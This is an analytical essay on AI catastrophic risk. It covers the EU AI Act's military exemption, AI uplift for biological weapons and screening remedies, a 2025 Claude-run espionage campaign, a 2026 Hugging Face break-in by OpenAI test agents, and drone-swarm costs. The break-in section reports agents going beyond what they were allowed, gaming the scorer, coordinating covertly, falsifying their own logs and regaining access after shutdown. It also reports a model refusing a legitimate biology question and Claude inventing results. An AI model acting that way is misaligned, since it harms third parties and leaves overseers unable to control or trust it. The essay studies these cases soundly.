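Under Article 2(3), the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers any type of organisation, including private contractors. According to the preamble, the exemption exists because national security remains the responsibility of the individual member states and because international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

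The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. The Act still covers the civilian uses of a product that also has military ones, and it covers a military system if police later use it for law enforcement. Suppose the army in the example had adapted a commercial general-purpose model. The model's developer would still have duties under the Act for the version it sells to the public. If the model was among the most capable, these duties would include assessing large-scale risks such as cyber offence and loss of control. But the Act would not require anyone to assess what the army's version might do to a power grid in wartime.

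International humanitarian law forbids deliberate attacks on hospitals and requires commanders to take precautions to spare civilians. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. But each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results, so outsiders may never learn whether anyone tested how an AI agent behaves when disabling a hospital's power supply is the fastest way to reach a target.

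## Help with biological weapons

The clearest case of misuse is a person asking an AI system for help with a biological weapon and getting it. The person wants to cause harm, and the system makes it easier by obeying. The danger of biological weapons is much older than chatbots, and past attempts give some idea of what stops people who want to kill on a large scale.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the state programmes

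On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that hoped to hasten the end of the world, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult had come to rely on chemical weapons such as sarin after its biological weapons failed. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its biological programme as the most extensive yet discovered outside a government. Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of the programme had studied veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax bacteria, apparently without making anyone ill. Members who accidentally exposed themselves also stayed healthy.

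Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study based on interviews with cult members, some of them on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) later expanded it. A news item from CNAS, the think tank that published the study, quotes him on the main difficulty: "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (*Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). A trained chemist, by contrast, can follow a recipe.

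Specialists call this kind of skill tacit knowledge. Olvera points out in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, but biologists learn to carry them out by working beside someone experienced and failing many times. Bleek thinks the Aum cult faced so many obstacles that overcoming any one of them would not have been enough. Its leader concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. But Aum is a single, very odd case, and Bleek blames its bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more careful group might get further.

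Governments had the skill that Aum lacked. About 15 countries are known to have had biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that they lay in a line downwind of a military plant. The Soviet Union had already joined the treaty banning such weapons. The army did not intend to kill its own citizens, so even expert staff and state money did not guarantee that only the intended victims would suffer.

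AI probably helps a state like this less than it helps a small group, because the state can already hire virologists. States also have a reason to hold back, since a contagious disease could spread to their own people, but that would not deter a cult that looks forward to the apocalypse.

### The number of people able to act

Few people both want to carry out a biological attack and have the skill to do it. Whoever posted anthrax to US media offices and senators in 2001, infecting 22 people and killing five, may have been an exception. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. David Manheim, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, says the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it, and his answer is that most people don't want to do it. Dario Amodei,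 the head of the AI company Anthropic, worries that AI will give the skill to people who want to carry out an attack but don't know how.

The argument is a multiplication. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one capable person in a million wants mass death. One estimate puts the number of people with the talent, training and access to make a new pathogen at 30,000. The expected number of attackers is then

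30,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.03.

If AI raised the number of capable people to 3 million, the expected number of attackers would be 3. Assuming people decide independently whether to attack, the chance of at least one attacker would rise from about 3 per cent to about 95 per cent, even though nobody had become more malicious.

Nobody has measured the one-in-a-million share of capable people who want mass death, and it may change as more people become capable. A virologist spends years among colleagues who might notice something wrong, and has a career to lose. People who acquire the skill from a chatbot don't go through those years or have that career at stake, so the share who want mass death could be higher among them. It could also be lower if many of those who learn a little biology this way have no interest in using it.

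The multiplication also treats capability as something a person either has or lacks. In practice, an attacker needs a workable plan, materials, successful laboratory work and a way to release the result. If a would-be attacker had a one-in-ten chance at each of these four stages, the chance of getting through all of them would be one in 10,000. An AI system that made the planning perfect would raise that to one in 1,000, and this tenfold increase is the most that planning advice could achieve. In general, if a share *q* of people would have overcome an obstacle anyway, removing it multiplies the success rate by at most 1/*q*. The effect of AI therefore depends on how much of the difficulty lies in knowing what to do and how much lies in materials and laboratory work.

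Automation could eventually reduce the need for human laboratory work as well. In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which people still had to keep running. The system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein from $698 to $422 per gram.

### What the trials found

"Uplift" is researchers' term for how much AI increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with the tools available without it. The best experiment on uplift in a real laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), conducted in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models with no safety filters.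 Participants worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI somewhat reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

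People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users trusted their assistants less as the weeks went by.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the main outcome. Experts had forecast that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish, but far fewer did. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. They also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Most importantly, the trial tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since released several generations of better ones.

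*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, focusing on one task that began with a planning step on the computer. The original paper counted 56 of the 60 AI users who reached this step as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that many of them had ordered both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Bad advice therefore caused more of the failures, and difficulty with the hands-on work fewer, than had first appeared.

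In the earlier formula, *q* for the planning step was 29 out of 60. Perfect advice would have roughly doubled the number of successes at most, from 12 to about 25, and only if the participants who planned badly were as skilled at the practical work as the rest, which they may well not have been. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but it doesn't show how much more.

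AI helps novices more with biology tasks done entirely on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, contrasts this figure with the modest gains in the laboratory. One of the eight sets, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, human experts averaged 22 per cent on it, novices with AI 28 per cent, and the latest models on their own 55 to 61 per cent. The novices seem to have got much less from the models than the models could offer, though part of the gap may be due to the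 newer models being better.

AI agents may need less help from their users. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading agents match or exceed human experts on tasks that combine biology and programming. An agent could therefore do some of the planning that the novices of 2025 got wrong, but it still could not do their laboratory work.

### What the developers concluded

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards when a model may have reached one. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. This does not mean they found that the models would provide such help, as they may only have run out of tests that the models fail.

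Anthropic's experiments show how uncertain the companies' evidence was. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic found no significant uplift among 30 experts in 2024, and no evidence of it in an eight-person laboratory trial in 2025. But a controlled trial with Claude Opus 4 gave an uplift ratio of 2.53, compared with 1.70 for the smaller Sonnet 4.

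Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for help with known weapons and one for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, it wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic made this judgement itself, about a product it sells. The finding about well-resourced attackers does not contradict the laboratory trial, which tested novices. Helping novices increases the number of possible attackers, while helping a well-resourced group mostly increases the damage that one attacker can do.

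Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's Beam model helped novices with planning more than Kimi K3, a rival model that anyone can download. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody did any laboratory work. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Until someone completes such a trial, any claim that current AI can or cannot take a novice through the laboratory work rests on extrapolation.

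### Older remedies and new ones

Governments already restrict who may handle dangerous pathogens, and they can also restrict research. In July 2026 the White House announced a policy against experiments that make pathogens more dangerous and against some research abroad. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy replaces rules based on a limited list of pathogens with an assessment of what the research could lead to. AI companies can similarly limit their most capable biological tools to researchers whose identity they have checked.

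Another remedy is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Suppliers compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and verify the customer. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus chemically, two decades before ChatGPT. Screening was voluntary for most of that time.

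On 5 November 2026 the US government attached two conditions to federal research money. Recipients must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, and machines that print DNA in their laboratories must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and that Congress would have to pass a law to include them. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI had already signed an open letter asking for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread abroad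 because foreign suppliers want to sell in the United States.

AI can also help people evade screening. A study published in *Science* in October 2025 showed in computer tests that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past screening software. Screening companies distributed fixes before the study appeared, but such repairs will need continued funding.

AI developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, as a chemistry teacher might. But a model often cannot tell who is asking, so a strict one also refuses honest people. In the blog post *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist asked several models to research a method of preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor and four leading models that anyone can download all answered, and the biologist gave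 the best answers 85 per cent. One question is weak evidence of how often this happens, but in this case the refusal wasted an honest researcher's time and would not have kept the answer from anyone else.

Public-health defence works even if all other safeguards fail. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against a pandemic whether it began in nature or in a laboratory. If such measures stopped an attack early, it might kill hundreds of people instead of causing a global catastrophe. RAND, a US research organisation, has studied whether a pandemic or nuclear war could cause human extinction.

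### Why these remedies do not depend on solving the control problem

A supplier can reject an order for dangerous DNA, and a vaccine can protect against disease, whether the customer learned what to buy from a chatbot or a textbook. These remedies act on people, materials and disease, so they would be just as useful if every AI system were perfectly obedient.

Refusals are a partial exception, since the developer has to get the model to follow the company's rules when a user wants something else. If an outsider talks a company's chatbot into helping with a weapon, they have exploited a control failure. But this is a small part of the control problem, because the developer doesn't need to be able to correct a system more intelligent than any human. The developer can also back up an unreliable model with a separate filter, a limit on who may have an account, or staff who review suspicious conversations.

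A real control failure in biology would be, for example, an agent with a harmless research goal taking a dangerous step that nobody had asked for. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* takes this possibility seriously but finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project on its own.

Openly releasing a model weakens the remedies that depend on its developer. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can run the model on their own computers. The developer can no longer see what users ask, close their accounts or take the model back. Users with some technical skill can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing. An attacker who does this has become the operator, so the case is clearly one of misuse. Openness also has benefits, as the biologist with the unanswered question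 found.

Developers often defend an open release by arguing that it adds little to the help already available, and Reflection chose Kimi K3 for its comparison to measure this marginal risk. The argument is sound for any single release but can mislead over a series, because each new model becomes the baseline for the next. If ten models in a row each gave an attacker 10 per cent more help than the one before, the last would give about 2.6 times as much as the model before the first, though no single step had looked large. DNA suppliers could still screen orders and hospitals could still treat patients, since neither relies on the developer's control over the model.

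## Two computer intrusions, one ordered by people and one not

Computer security allows a closer comparison of misuse and control risks than biology does, because AI agents have broken into organisations both with and without human orders. In 2025 hackers directed Anthropic's Claude to break into companies and government agencies. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had told them to. Both times, the agents searched for weak points, used other people's credentials (passwords and digital keys), moved deeper into the victims' networks and copied private data.

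### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company noticed in mid-September of that year. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

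People chose the targets and set groups of Claude agents to work on them. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work on their own, at times sending several requests per second. People stepped in at a few points to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a victim's database, and a person took five to twenty minutes to decide what to keep.

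These figures measure labour, which is a poor guide to responsibility. A general who orders a battle is responsible for it, even though the soldiers may put in far more hours. This campaign was misuse because people wanted the harm. The agents were doing what the group had told them to do, so perfect obedience would not have prevented it.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The group had to check everything, and Anthropic considers this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Judged by the two questions, the inventions were small control failures within a case of misuse. They helped the victims, because more of the 30 organisations might have lost data if the agents had done exactly what their operators wanted.

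### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Anthropic believes this was the first documented cyberattack on such a scale that an AI system carried out mostly without human intervention. Several security researchers were unimpressed. According to CyberScoop, a computer security news site, Kevin Beaumont criticised the company for a lack of transparency and said that existing tools could already do what it described. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* adds that he complained about the lack of indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have broken into their systems. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that another researcher, Dan Tentler, found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else, and that some researchers suspected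 the announcement was marketing.

The most serious complaint is the lack of transparency, because the main numbers come only from Anthropic. The company can see what people do with Claude but not what they do in other programs, so it could easily have underestimated the human share of the work. It also sells Claude, and a story about how much Claude can do is partly good publicity. Still, the account is plausible. CyberScoop points out that researchers at New York University had built a similar system earlier in 2025, using a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack (in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment).

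These doubts do not affect the classification. The campaign would still be misuse if people had done half of the work instead of a tenth, though it would look more like traditional hacking. The human share matters more for estimating how many skilled people an attacker needs. If Anthropic's estimate is roughly right, a small team can now run an operation that once required a large one.

It is harder to decide whose wishes count. Misuse is the better description of this case, because the group was Claude's operator and Claude obeyed it. Judged by Anthropic's wishes, it would be outsiders exploiting a control failure, since Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work and the group got it to do the work anyway.

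The other description is still useful because it draws attention to how reliably Claude refuses, which Anthropic can improve. Anthropic also acted against the people themselves. Over ten days it closed their accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic could do none of this if a state used its own model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. It ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and intended each agent to work alone.

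The test's creators had unintentionally included many impossible tasks, in which the flaw in the program could not be used to break in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) counts 198 tasks out of 898 that no model has ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

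The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate with each other, but on 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave notes in a shared internal service, and others soon replied. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

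OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used this message board. But of the 533 agents already active on it when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They also obtained some of the company's credentials and copied four private collections of its code.

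No person ordered any of this. The agents did give one another orders, but those orders originated with agents too. A few coordinators handed out assignments, and the agents developed conventions for claiming a job or vetoing another agent's. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 25 gave an assignment from another agent as one of their reasons. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents when it gave them a tool for doing so, which may have made them more willing to follow such messages.

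### What the agents were after

OpenAI explains the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions online. It calls this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the system's makers did not intend. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Of the 100 agents, 97 mentioned the scorer as a reason for joining, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The two accounts are compatible because many agents had both reasons, and either way they wanted a passing mark on a task they could not do.

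The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours of the first message on the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They held back because the paper that describes ExploitGym had led them to expect that the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They broke into a company to get around this check, which OpenAI had not set up. The agents could have submitted their answers and received perfect scores without the break-in.

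Despite this error about the scorer, the break-in was not an innocent mistake, because many agents recognised that it was out of scope. Their written reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues examined in August, casts doubt on a July report in Fortune (2026) that the AI had not known it was hacking and was just completing a task. OpenAI's instructions had made clear that agents should use only the flaw named in the task, and one agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some asked whether the attack was ethical. One refused to take part. Another decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but went on using the stolen credentials. Such hesitation very rarely changed what the agents did.

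The evidence about motives has serious limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack (nearly all the rest ran on an unreleased research model). Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them, and that they had no time to check its classification of motives in detail. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what caused its behaviour. The evidence that the break-in happened does not depend on this investigation, since Hugging Face discovered it in its own systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

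### Misalignment and negligence

The break-in was a control failure under the two questions, because nobody wanted it and perfect obedience would have prevented it. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do with a particular flaw. An agent that did what OpenAI wanted would have reported that its task was impossible, and the company would have learned something useful about its test.

People nevertheless did a lot to make it possible. They told agents to attack software, gave them impossible tasks, switched off safeguards and left a shared service within reach. OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents using the shared service as a message board, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week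 later the agents' traffic brought the service down, and OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator rights over it. The company made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for such incidents had understood how important the message board was, and a new message board appeared the next day.

Careless training by OpenAI also helped to produce the misalignment. Some training tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents that got around the obstacle by improper means sometimes earned a reward. In May, for example, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking whether any other agent had it. A different agent, told to recreate a hidden program, instead broke into where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and earned a reward for the copy. OpenAI later found that this kind of cheating had become more frequent over the training runs.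 It had also trained the research model to be highly persistent, which is valuable when a task can be solved. The misalignment led the agents to try to get out, and they succeeded because of gaps in the isolation.

The number of agents also matters. Suppose each of *n* agents independently has a small probability *p* of looking for a way out and finding one. The chance that at least one succeeds is

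1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p*, the chance that a single agent gets out, is one in 10,000, a laboratory that tests one agent will almost certainly see nothing wrong. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one gets out is about 86 per cent. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack outside systems during this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in its commercial products. If *p* were 100 times smaller, the chance that at least one of the 20,000 gets out would be about 2 per cent. These values of *p* are invented, and the calculation assumes that agents act independently, which OpenAI's did not. An agent that discovered something could post it for hundreds of others, so a single success did far more damage than it would have alone.

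| | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Hugging Face break-in, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Did a person want the harm?** | Yes, the people who chose the targets | No |
| **Would perfect obedience to the operator have prevented it?** | No, and it might have made the harm worse | Yes |
| **What people contributed** | The targets and approval of the main steps | A hacking test with impossible tasks, gaps in isolation and missed warnings |
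| **What the AI agents contributed** | 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate | The choice of target and the attack itself |
| **Kind of harm** | Misuse | Control failure with negligence |

Calling the break-in a control failure does not excuse OpenAI, and a court could hold the company responsible for the damage whatever the agents' reasoning contained. The classification helps in deciding what to repair, because closing the gaps alone would have left OpenAI with models that looked for new ones.

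### Was it an ordinary security failure?

Some readers of the postmortem saw little in it that was specific to AI. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses on weak monitoring and governance and on the warnings OpenAI missed. On this view, the company ran a dangerous test in a poorly contained environment, and the remedy is better containment.

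The best general argument for this view, *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), predates the break-in. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which people still consider normal technologies, and rejects treating AI as "akin to a separate species". Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without any single scientific breakthrough, by using many ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system can access. They also expect organisations to give AI systems important work only after the systems have proved reliable in less important work. If a system deceives its makers, they consider that an engineering problem to solve during development and use.

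Much of what happened in July 2026 fits this argument. The agents had more access than they needed, and an alarm reached people who could have stopped the test. OpenAI's planned improvements include stronger isolation, better monitoring and a clearer procedure for incidents, and it might have chosen to improve the same areas after an intrusion by human hackers. OpenAI also offers its customers a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. When the company ran this model on records of the attack, the model flagged most of the dangerous actions. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum essay that predates the break-in, calls it deeply wrong to think that AI can be controlled without technical breakthroughs. The essay may be right about future systems, but OpenAI could probably have prevented this attack with methods it already had.

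Unlike the hazard in an ordinary accident, however, OpenAI's agents chose their own means. Gas leaking from a chemical plant does not search for another way out once engineers have sealed the crack. In early July, OpenAI erased its agents' old message board and closed the route by which they had gained administrator rights. Within about a day of the restart, agents had found a new way to exchange notes and a new route to the internet through a flaw that nobody had known about. They then divided the work and built on one another's discoveries.

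The agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, which engineers need to find out what went wrong. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, all of them small and obvious trials. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation under the same title, writes that the agents were mainly trying to fool the automated scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But a false record can still mislead an engineer, even if the agent meant it for the scorer.

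A defender of the ordinary view could reply that security engineers deal every day with opponents who choose their own means, such as burglars and the people behind GTG-1002. This is a good reply, and it explains why OpenAI's repairs look so familiar. But a burglar comes from outside and already has a purpose, whereas OpenAI built this opponent, trained it to be persistent and supplied its computing power. OpenAI cannot deter an agent with the threat of prison, but it can change how it trains the next one, which a bank cannot do with robbers.

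That requires finding out which parts of the training produced the behaviour, which stronger isolation would not reveal. OpenAI's postmortem has separate chapters of lessons for security and for alignment. CyberScoop reported that the company concluded the break-in was a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". A company may prefer whichever explanation makes it look less careless, so OpenAI's word alone should not settle the matter, but the agents' repeated search for new routes supports the same conclusion.

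The break-in also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI systems will have to earn trust before they receive important work. These agents reached another company's systems during a test of how dangerous they were, before OpenAI had trusted them with anything important. Gradual deployment offers less protection if a model can do damage before anyone deploys it.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all this and still regard the agents' choice of means as a fault that engineers can correct. The remaining disagreement is about whether ordinary methods will keep up as agents get better at finding ways around them, and one incident cannot settle that. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might also be the last. What she and her colleagues found gives good support for calling it a major warning shot,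 but her suggestion that it might be the last is a forecast about how capable the next systems to escape will be.

### An unwanted act and a lasting loss of control

The break-in shows that AI agents can take harmful action in the real world that no person has ordered, even when their own reasoning identifies it as outside their task. People were still able to stop the agents. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and had reportedly shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July. It then found a version it had missed and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI could switch the models off once it knew that it should, because they ran on its own computers.

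OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents only on 20 July, nine days after they had first run commands on Hugging Face's machines. Wiener had warned about this kind of delay. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI had asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

The transcripts show little sign of the resistance to shutdown that Bostrom's argument would lead us to expect from a capable system with the wrong goal. When the agents' stolen credentials stopped working, one agent reported it on the message board and others decided to wait. Some even agreed to end their own runs early, as experiments that could help the rest learn about the scorer. This doesn't refute Bostrom, because he argues that agents will preserve themselves when doing so serves their goals, and many of these agents already thought they had failed their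 task. The transcripts give more support to his prediction that agents will gather generally useful resources. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 66 were interested in credentials or computing infrastructure that they could share.

But the attack was a poor test of whether the agents would resist. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, though they suspect an outside process ended the runs. The attack had therefore already lost most of its strength by the time Hugging Face shut them out. The investigation did not cover what happened inside OpenAI after 13 July, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

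OpenAI reports that the following week, on 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights over the internal service. They then gained control of other parts of the company's research systems, which set off the alarm that finally led OpenAI to the cause. An operator that stops one group of agents therefore also has to find and remove what the group left behind, or the next group may start from where it finished.

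Whether OpenAI lost control in the meantime depends on how one defines loss of control, but any loss was temporary. The agents would have needed an advantage that OpenAI could not take away to make it last, such as a copy of the model running on computers OpenAI could not reach. A loss of control can also last because people depend on the system. OpenAI could easily abandon a test that no customer was using, but an army whose agents were defending its networks during a war would have to weigh the danger of leaving them on against the danger of switching them off.

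## Swarms of autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. One weapon does no more damage than the gun or explosive it carries, so a catastrophe would require many of them. A general who wants to kill a million people with rifles needs many soldiers, some of whom may refuse. With enough autonomous drones, the general needs only the people who launch them. Under the two questions, this killing would be misuse, because a person wants it and perfectly obedient drones would carry it out.

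### Autonomous weapons in use

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that an autonomous weapon, once activated, attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a stored description of a target. The person who launched it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. A weapon's appearance, its use of AI and the number of people it kills do not make it autonomous. A drone that a pilot steers by video, for example, is not autonomous.

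Some weapons have long worked without human guidance. Maas and colleagues mention Second World War torpedoes that homed in on sound, and the automatic guns that dozens of countries use to defend their ships against missiles. A 2017 survey found 49 deployed systems that could engage targets without a human operator.

It is harder to establish how often autonomous weapons have attacked people. A UN report in 2021 suggested that the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya on its own. Israel used drone swarms in Gaza the same year to find, identify and strike targets. Drones capable of full autonomy have reportedly flown in Ukraine since 2022, but Maas and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had used them in that mode. Autonomous attacks are generally hard to confirm because such drones can fly with or without a pilot, and the wreckage may not show which.

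By June 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross considered autonomous weapons "already a reality" (*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). Activists told the Los Angeles Times that armed drones capable of striking targets independently had appeared in some conflict zones but were not yet widely deployed (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). A swarm large enough to cause a global catastrophe is therefore still hypothetical.

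### What a swarm attack would cost

The best-known cost estimate comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which produced the *Slaughterbots* films. In them, tiny drones with explosive charges hunt down individual people. Aguirre suggests that such a drone could cost as little as $100, Maas and colleagues report. If half the drones succeed, each death takes two drones, or $200. He doubles this to cover delivery, for a total of $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths.

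In general, if a drone costs *c*, succeeds with probability *s*, and delivery multiplies the bill by *d*, killing *N* people costs

*N* × *c* × *d* / *s*.

The table extends Aguirre's figures to larger numbers. Only the cost in the first row is his, and the rest is arithmetic. The weights are based on Alexey Turchin's estimate, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, that a dangerous drone would weigh about 100 grams.

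| Deaths | Drones | Cost | Weight of the drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200,000 | $40 million | 20 tonnes |
| 1 million | 2 million | $400 million | 200 tonnes |
| 8 billion | 16 billion | $3.2 trillion | 1.6 million tonnes |

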